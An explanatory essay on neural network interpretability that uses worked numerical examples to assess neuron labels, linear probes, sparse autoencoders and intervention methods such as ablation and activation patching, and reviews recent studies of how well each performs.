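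The danger with this idea is that a patient investigator can link almost any two things through a chain of small steps. Watching the neuron during training partly guards against this, because the links should appear in the right order. Cammarata says he has done this and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. But knowing a neuron's history doesn't make its label any shorter, because a label for the "iy" neuron that left out "do it yourself" would still make wrong predictions.

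### Ninety per cent of neuron poles

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a modern, openly available language model. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron *poles* have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

Poles exist because neurons in such models can have strongly negative activations as well as positive ones. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the incoming vector, a gate g and a value u, and combines them:

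activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

With g = 2, the activation is about 5.3 when u = 3 and about −5.3 when u = −3. With g = −4, the gate is almost closed, so u = 3 gives only −0.2. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. A large negative activation therefore adds a multiple of −w, which can have a quite different effect from adding w. Cammarata's audit counts large positive and large negative activations separately.

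The 90 per cent figure is a share of poles, not of neurons. If the tidy poles were scattered at random, 81 per cent of neurons would be tidy at both ends, and some of those would still do two unrelated things, one at each end.

The figure also depends on how weak an activation the investigator includes. A neuron for Donald Trump activates weakly for people related to him, and a Titanic neuron activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and says he included a number largely because early readers felt lost without one. He warns against relying on it as a precise score.

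The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures come from different tests, so they are not evidence that the share of interpretable neurons rose. OpenAI's project scored machine-written labels by simulation on an older model, while Cammarata's audit assessed whether a neuron's triggers belong together. A neuron could easily pass the audit and fail the simulation.

### What a neuron adds

Labels based on inputs can also miss what a neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active when a prompt asks about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, but an automated label written from its inputs doesn't mention John.

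Shone and Dunlap did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so it is a check on neurons by researchers outside Goodfire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This fits the small network of Ramsey and colleagues, which had reusable parts for *dogs* and *fur* but apparently none for *dogs have fur*.

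### Three measurements from Goodfire

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, appeared in November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLPs consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each word fragment to a few of them. Cammarata is a co-author, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

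Tigges and colleagues first asked how many neurons the model needs at any moment. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert activations to zero for each word fragment, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. If the loss started at 2, it would rise by 0.058. This could happen if p fell by about 6 per cent for every fragment, which hardly matters, or if 99 fragments in 100 were unaffected and p fell by a factor of about 330 for the hundredth. A small rise in loss therefore suggests that the model still predicts typical text well, but it is weak evidence about rare behaviour. It also doesn't measure whether the remaining neurons mean anything.

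They next tested whether descriptions predict when a neuron fires. Research agents, language models that run experiments by themselves, wrote the descriptions. Another model, given a description and a passage, could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. Hardly any of it would mention Colorado, for example, so even a vague description of a Colorado neuron would do well. Telling Colorado from Utah would be a harder test. Also, if a neuron rarely fires, most of the passages the model flags could be mistakes. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the model is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of passage. Out of 100,000 passages, it would flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and 4,995 where it doesn't, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged passages would be correct.

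The most demanding test replaces the neuron with its description. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then supplied activations that a simulator had guessed from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.10, of which at most 0.08 is repairable. The description would recover 0.058, or 58 per cent of the total increase. The test covers only the neuron's strong activations, but it is better than a correlation because it weights each wrong guess by its effect on the model's output.

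The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion word fragments. This would be hard with labels that described only the corpus, as the labels in BERT did.

So when a typical neuron in this model fires strongly, it has a main role that a person can describe. Most of a neuron's influence comes from the top and bottom 3 per cent of its range. Tigges and colleagues also traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". They found that most neurons have only one mode or one that matters far more than the rest, though they agree that some neurons are polysemantic.

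### More neurons in bigger models

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measuring how many neurons each model had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number of neurons per word fragment went up, because the models grew much faster than the share fell.

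| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per word fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The post also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-on expert untouched. If that expert is counted, their test kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons rather than 7.8 per cent.

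Reading 286,000 labels at one a second would take 79 hours and explain only a single word fragment. Such an explanation would fail the test of being simple enough to understand, even if every label were perfect. Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons than keeping the whole model running. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026), which came out before Goodfire's essay, found that neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used this to trace circuits made of neurons.

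### What the critics dispute

Several researchers objected to Cammarata's essay in October, before the companion paper came out. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting on three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University regarded the essay as little more than a hunch, and said a hunch does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic picture, and said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall state of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

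Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the field's success stories were multiplying fast. His complaint about a hunch is somewhat weaker now that Tigges and colleagues have published measurements.

Hilton's objection is harder to answer with such measurements. Someone could label nearly every neuron and still understand very little, because each label describes one neuron, while the network's answer depends on how many neurons combine. In the loan example, someone could correctly label the two hidden neurons of network A "income" and "postcode" without noticing that the network does not use the postcode. Cammarata replied to his critics that some readers had taken his claims too far, that he was not announcing a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

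There is also some direct evidence against neurons, although it comes from an old network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that explanations of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, were less complete and harder to understand when based on its neurons than when based on the directions in which its activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that newer architectures are cleaner, but that would need to be checked for each network.

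The choice of texts also matters, because a method that works on ordinary text may not work in unfamiliar situations. Anticipating harmful behaviour in such situations was one of the original reasons for studying networks from inside, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

A network could have both interpretable neurons and superposition if the superposition occurs elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for space is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons, where interference would create too much noise. If so, labelling every neuron would still leave out the residual stream, which has no neurons to label.

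### Training a probe

A probe is a classifier trained to read a property from the whole vector of activations. The investigator chooses the property in advance, rather than asking what a given neuron represents. Researchers have trained probes to identify parts of speech, detect harmful requests, and predict whether the model's answer will be correct.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that well-chosen neurons detect harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This result would follow if the information were spread across many neurons. Suppose each of 100 neurons is, on average, a fifth of a standard deviation more active for harmful text. Each one alone would classify a text correctly 54 per cent of the time. If their random variations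 are independent, a probe that adds up all 100 would be correct 84 per cent of the time.

The usual probe computes a weighted sum of the activations h and turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for examples that have the property and low for the others. The investigator then measures accuracy on examples the probe hasn't seen. In the four-neuron code for coloured shapes, a probe for red could have the weights (½, ½, ½, ½) and b = −2. A picture with red 4 and circle 2 gives the activations (3, 1, 3, 1), so the sum is 4 − 2 = 2 and p = 0.88. With blue in place of red, the activations are (3, 1, −1, −3), so the sum is −2 and p = 0.12.

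But the probe learns whatever separates its training examples. If every training picture contains either red 4 with circle 2 or blue 4 with square 2, the weights (1, 0, 1, 0) and b = −3 also classify them all correctly. This probe adds the red and circle values, so it classifies a faint red (2) with a strong square (4) as blue, and a faint blue (2) with a strong circle (4) as red. Testing it on new pictures with the same colour and shape pairings won't reveal these errors.

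### Did the network learn it, or did the probe?

A probe can also learn from its training data what it was meant to find in the model. Suppose we want to know whether a language model represents the difference between nouns and verbs. The activations nearly always reveal which word the model is processing, so a flexible probe can memorize that "table" is a noun and "arrive" is a verb. It will score well on new sentences because the same words recur, even if the model doesn't use parts of speech.

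John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, which they called a control task. The investigator gives each word a random label and keeps it fixed, so that "table" might always be 1 and "arrive" always 1 too, while "river" is always 0. The network can't have learned these labels, because they didn't exist when it was trained. Whatever the probe achieves above chance on them, it achieved by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang therefore subtract:

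selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

With invented numbers, two probes might compare like this:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple weighted sum | 94% | 66% | 28 points |
| Small neural network | 96% | 93% | 3 points |

The second probe is more accurate, but its score is poor evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang found that the choice of measure can change a conclusion. In ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech, but probes on the second layer were much more selective.

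Control tasks detect memorizing and little else. They wouldn't reveal that the probe for red was partly responding to circles, and they don't show that training put the information there. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that probing, among other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested.

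A probe can succeed even on an untrained network, because a random layer scrambles its input but often doesn't destroy it. Suppose an untrained loan network has neurons that compute income + 2 × postcode and income − postcode. A probe can recover the postcode exactly by subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 3. To show that training produced what a probe finds, an investigator therefore has to compare the trained network with a random one.

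### Information that the network doesn't use

Even a selective probe that beats the random network may have found something irrelevant to the network's answer. The experiments by Huang and Chang and by Tiwari and colleagues showed this by changing activations. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues had shown it in 2021 by changing the training data. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as tense was the same throughout and so could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the trained networks. They could also recover it in another experiment, where the property varied at random, with no relation to the correct answer.

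This makes sense, because training rewards a network for correct answers and generally doesn't penalize it for keeping information it doesn't need.

Even a direction that affects the output may not represent a single concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that pushed a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. If the vector stood for one concept, adding more of it should only have strengthened that concept. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each produced one task when added alone but produced an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt agrees that linear probes work well, but advises judging them by how well they monitor a model, without assuming that the network uses their directions as concepts.

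## Learned dictionaries of features

A probe can detect only the property its trainer chose in advance, and a neuron label describes only one axis of the activation space. To avoid both limits, researchers turned to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to find meaningful directions in the first network's activations without a preset list of concepts. The SAE produces a dictionary of thousands or millions of directions, and any activation vector should be roughly the sum of a few of them.

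### Three features and a remainder

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activation vector x into a list f of feature strengths, most of which are zero. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f is the sparse code. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds the results. The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has neurons, often 32 times as many, because it is meant to undo superposition.

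Suppose the dictionary for our four-neuron network of coloured shapes has six entries, the original four concepts plus stripes and dots. One picture produces the activations (6, 1.2, 3, 0.8). A simplified encoder multiplies these activations by each feature's direction, subtracts a threshold (the bias) and replaces negative results with zero.

| Feature | Direction | Reading | Threshold | Strength |
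|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| blue | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 1.7 | 2 | 0 |
| circle | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| square | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 1.3 | 2 | 0 |
| striped | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| dotted | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.2 | 3 | 0 |

The decoder then adds up the three active features:

4 × red + 2 × circle + 3 × striped = (6, 1, 3, 1)

The SAE represents the picture as red, circular and striped, with an error of (0, 0.2, 0, −0.2) that no feature accounts for. The thresholds remove interference. For example, half of the reading of 6 for stripes comes from red and circle. But the thresholds are the same for every picture, so this encoder would detect no features in a picture that contained only stripes at strength 3.

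Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is 0.08 in the example. The second is the sparsity penalty, here 9λ, which discourages the SAE from describing every vector with small amounts of many directions. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions but worse reconstructions. Trainers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. Some designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the K largest strengths.

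The features come without names, so researchers label them and score the labels in much the same way as for neurons. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), warn against judging a dictionary by its average label score and recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often. Otherwise, a dictionary could score very well because most of its features stand for particular pairs of words, even if a few features that nobody can interpret do most of the reconstruction.

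### The hope of finding the real units

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer and decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Anthropic called these features "better units of analysis than individual neurons" in its announcement. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic's customers were using, and extracted millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The programmer Simon Willison was struck by the separate features for sycophantic praise and sarcastic praise.

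If such features were the network's real units, researchers could list them all and perhaps verify that a model will never lie. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) traces this ambition to the field's early writings. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), it would require a unique and complete set of features, each of them atomic, meaning that it doesn't break down into smaller ones.

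### Blue squares and Einstein

The features in a dictionary depend on its size. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, this feature split into three, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. This effect, called feature splitting, does little harm by itself, since people can choose a coarse or fine description to suit the task.

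Larger dictionaries also merge concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one per colour and one per shape, so two are active for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, even if the network stores colour and shape separately.

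Leask and colleagues looked for such merged features by training an SAE on another SAE. They took the 49,152 directions in a dictionary for GPT-2 and described each one as a sum of about four entries from a new dictionary of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. Many features are therefore not atomic, but the parts account for only 55 per cent of the variance in the original directions, so the Einstein feature may well represent something that these parts leave out.

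### Same data, different dictionary

SAEs of the same size can still find different features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They matched the features of the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the matching with the highest average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46° or less).

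By this fairly generous standard, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42 per cent of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865. The closest feature in the second SAE responded, roughly, to characters inside longer words, so training only that SAE would not have revealed the country-name feature.

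The overlap between two dictionaries depends on how they are built and trained. Longer training increased it, while larger dictionaries reduced it. The older design with the sparsity penalty was more stable than TopK, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used it with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90 per cent of features in common. So the 30 per cent figure isn't universal, but the lower overlap between larger dictionaries is discouraging for anyone who hoped they would converge.

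A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), makes the disagreement look less serious. It estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, but groups of them covered the same few dimensions from run to run. Two SAEs can therefore find the same plane but represent it with different directions. This would be a natural outcome for something like the circle of weekdays, which has no preferred direction.

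An SAE is also a neural network, so it isn't very surprising that training can produce SAEs with different internals but similar performance, as with loan networks B and C. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its full title that functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

### A feature with holes in it

The sparsity penalty can also make a feature's label wrong in a way that is hard to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for "starts with S" and for the word "short", each active at strength 1 when it reads "short". If the SAE has one feature aligned with each direction, both activate and the penalty is 2λ. The SAE can instead point its "short" feature halfway between the two directions and leave "starts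 with S" off. The combined feature needs a strength of √2, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ and the reconstruction is still perfect. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short", an effect Chanin and colleagues call absorption.

In a toy model with four known features, the SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one could occur only with another, as "short" can occur only with "starts with S", the SAE's feature for the more general concept failed to activate when the more specific concept was present.

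The same thing happens in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. One feature in a public dictionary seems to detect words that start with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead. The "short" feature's direction points only about a fifth as much towards "starts with S" as the main feature's does, but the "short" feature is about five times as strong, so it supplies a similar amount of that information. Switching it off strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

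Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly won't reveal the problem, because they don't include the texts where the feature should have activated but didn't. An inactive "deception" feature therefore does not show that a model isn't being deceptive.

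### Trained dictionaries against random ones

The true features of a language model are unknown, so a dictionary can't be checked against them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. Each SAE had as many entries as there were features, and the right sparsity.

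When some features were common and others very rare, as seems to be the case in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. However, TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the other three designs found only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them and the other designs found almost none, though their reconstructions still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. TopK's result shows that the features could be found, so a good reconstruction appears to be poor evidence that an SAE has found them.

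On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose training was restricted. One version had fixed, random decoder directions. Another had a fixed, random encoder, so chance determined which inputs each feature responded to, apart from an adjustable threshold. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move only within 37° of their random starting points. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has found real features, the fully trained SAE should score much higher than the restricted versions.

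These scores are for BatchTopK, one of the designs, on Gemma-2-2B. The middle column gives the accuracy of a classifier that detects a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single most useful feature. Guessing would be right half the time. The last column measures whether changing the strengths of some features can change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

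| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Targeted editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels fitted the soft-frozen features almost as well as the trained ones. A model using the labels could tell passages that activated a feature from passages that did not with 88 per cent accuracy for the soft-frozen features and 90 per cent for the trained SAE's.

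Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the handicapped SAEs "match" the trained ones is too strong. Across the three model layers they tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two kinds of SAE perform equally well.

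The soft-frozen SAE is also not fully random. Its directions can turn by up to 37°, which is enough for one to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction it was originally orthogonal to. Its encoder can also learn which inputs each feature responds to, and the labels describe those inputs. With a random encoder, only about 30 per cent of features had a label accuracy above 70 per cent. But when the researchers limited the turn to about 18°, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and concept detection from 0.66 to 0.64. So trained SAEs beat chance, but by much less than their high scores suggest, and a score of 0.72 means little without a random dictionary's score for comparison.

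### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's error might be harmless noise, or it might contain something the network needs. To find out, researchers run the language model with x̂ in place of x and measure how much its predictions suffer. The usual score compares this damage with the damage from removing the activations altogether:

loss recovered = (loss with x removed − loss with x̂) / (loss with x removed − normal loss)

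If the normal loss is 3 and removing the activations raises it to 10, an SAE that recovers 98 per cent gives a loss of 3.14. The model then typically assigns the correct next word fragment a probability about 13 per cent lower than before.

For one layer of GPT-2, Leask and colleagues report that a dictionary of 768 features recovered 91.5 per cent of the loss and one of 98,304 features recovered 98.0 per cent, compared with replacing the layer's activations with zeros. Against the stricter baseline of replacing them with their average, the figures were 87.6 and 97.0 per cent. On either baseline, the dictionary 128 times as large recovered about three quarters of the loss that the smaller one did not.

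Small dictionaries fall short partly because they lack some concepts altogether. Leask and colleagues showed this by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, an operation they call stitching. Reconstruction tended to improve when the added feature was new to the smaller dictionary, and to get worse when it duplicated something already there, because the SAE then counted the same thing twice. For instance, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in the dictionary of 768. Wherever that feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's.

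### Harmful requests

An incomplete and somewhat arbitrary dictionary could still be useful. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported testing whether SAEs could help detect when users ask for help with something harmful, a task that matters to AI companies. They expected SAEs to do well on requests that differed from the training examples, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely than an ordinary probe to learn accidental quirks of those examples.

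They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, some harmful and some harmless. Many of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying. Some of the harmless prompts contained a harmful request in a harmless setting, such as a question about how many words the request had. The main test used 3,850 prompts from different collections, with jailbreaks and harmless settings that were not in the training data.

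| Classifier | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | essentially perfect | essentially perfect (0.999) |
| Best single SAE feature | clearly worse, even on the training examples | below the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | near perfect | distinctly worse |

The score of 0.999 is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAE classifiers did worst where the team had predicted they would have an advantage.

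The reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on x̂ instead of x, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on new kinds. A reconstruction that seems nearly perfect on familiar prompts can therefore lose information that a monitor needs on new ones.

The team offers several other explanations and doesn't claim to know which is right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even an ideal dictionary would do poorly. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns just as neatly as meaningful ones, in which case using only a few features wouldn't protect against them. These results, along with similar ones from other groups, led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority. It didn't abandon the method and still expected SAEs to help with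 puzzling failures in models.

### One hundred and thirteen tasks

One of those other groups, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), tested the same idea much more broadly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognizing basketball players' names or ungrammatical sentences. They made the tasks harder in four ways: few training examples, very unequal numbers of yes and no answers, wrong labels, and test inputs that differed from the training inputs.

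They tested whether someone choosing a probe would do better if SAE probes were also available. For each task, this imaginary user tried five ordinary kinds of probe, with or without SAE probes as extra options, picked the one that did best on a set of practice examples and applied it to the real test. With plenty of data, the user picked an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than with ordinary probes alone. Scarce or unbalanced data did not change this. With wrong labels or altered inputs, the practice examples no longer reliably showed which probe would do best, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with a standard one and found no overall advantage for the SAE probe.

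One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Their method used each feature's highest value in the text instead of its value at the last word fragment. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this change raised the share of tasks that SAEs won from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the share fell to 8.7 per cent when they gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, the team writes that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing in this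 way once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

### Concepts nobody thought to look for

All these comparisons start with a known concept and a set of labelled examples. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this is the wrong use for an SAE. An investigator has to think of harmful intent before training a probe for it, whereas a dictionary provides thousands of candidate concepts to search for ones that matter.

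Their main example concerns how many readers different news headlines attracted. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that best predicted readership and had a language model label them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or counting words and phrases, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. A similar study of the human judgements that companies use to train chatbots used SAE features and found that the raters often preferred toxic responses.

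SAE-like methods have also suggested explanations of a model's behaviour. Researchers found that after Claude wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model started the next line, which ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model was planning its rhyme, and the researchers tested the idea by changing the activations.

Many of the earlier objections don't rule out this use. A suggestion doesn't have to come from a unique or complete list, and an investigator can test it without relying on the SAE again. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, someone can mark every headline about protests and count how many readers each attracted. A feature that misses some instances of a concept may still point to the right concept. Seed dependence is even a reason to train several dictionaries, since each may suggest something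 the others miss.

Still, the headline study explains readers' behaviour, not a network's, and Smith and colleagues likewise found their SAE more useful for examining data than for examining the model. Using it, they discovered that one of their best features for detecting harmless prompts responded to question marks, and worked only because none of the harmful examples contained questions. They corrected the data, which presumably also helped the rival linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and reading what activated it most. That method requires existing labelled examples to train the probe. Neurons might also supply suggestions with less computation, since Arora and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's behaviour about as sparsely as SAE features do.

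An auditor who uses a dictionary this way can learn that a model may be relying on an unexpected concept. But an auditor who finds no worrying concepts in the dictionary can't conclude that the model has none. In the tests with known features, SAEs most often missed the rare concepts, which matter most in a safety audit.

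## Changing internal values to test what they do

A feature's label is a guess about its role in the network, and a high probe score doesn't prove the guess right. To test it, an investigator can run the network on an input, change one internal value partway through, and let the computation continue. This is the same kind of controlled experiment as varying one fact in a loan application, but the change is made inside the network.

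### Removing, replacing and adding

Researchers change internal values in three main ways. Ablation removes a value by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces it with the value it had when the network processed a different input. Steering adds something to it, usually a multiple of a chosen direction.

In loan network B, the postcode neuron alone sets the score. A southern applicant who earns 70,000 has a postcode value of −1, so the network rejects the application.

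| Change to the postcode neuron | New value | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | refuse |
| Ablation: set to zero | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| Patching: copy the value from a northerner | 1 | 1 | approve |
| Steering: add 3 | 2 | 2 | approve |

Judging by the decisions alone, someone would conclude from the ablation that the neuron doesn't matter, although it determines every decision. Replacing its value with the average wouldn't help, because half the applicants live in each part of the city, so the average is also 0. Ablation can also understate a part's importance in large networks. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions evidence that normally inactive parts of a language model can take over when an earlier part stops working. So an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that a part is unused. An ablation that changes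 the answer is better evidence that the network relied on the part, though zero may be a value that never normally occurs, and later layers can react oddly to it.

Patching replaces an activation with one from another real input, rather than with zero. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". We run it on "The Colosseum is in", but copy in one component's activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now outputs "Paris", the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks and that the model uses to name the city. That information could be the city, the country or the identity of the building. To narrow this down, we need pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect.

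Steering shows how the later layers respond to more of a direction, but not that the network ever varies that direction by itself. For example, no applicant has a postcode value of 2, so the last row of the table describes a situation that never arises for B.

A steering test can also miss a real effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports such a mistake in its own first experiments, which checked dictionary features in small models with known features. The experiments ignored sign when matching learned directions to true ones, so a direction and its exact opposite counted as equally good matches. But the steering code always pushed in the positive direction. In one model the matched direction pointed the opposite way from the true one, so steering pushed the output below zero, a ReLU set it to zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0.

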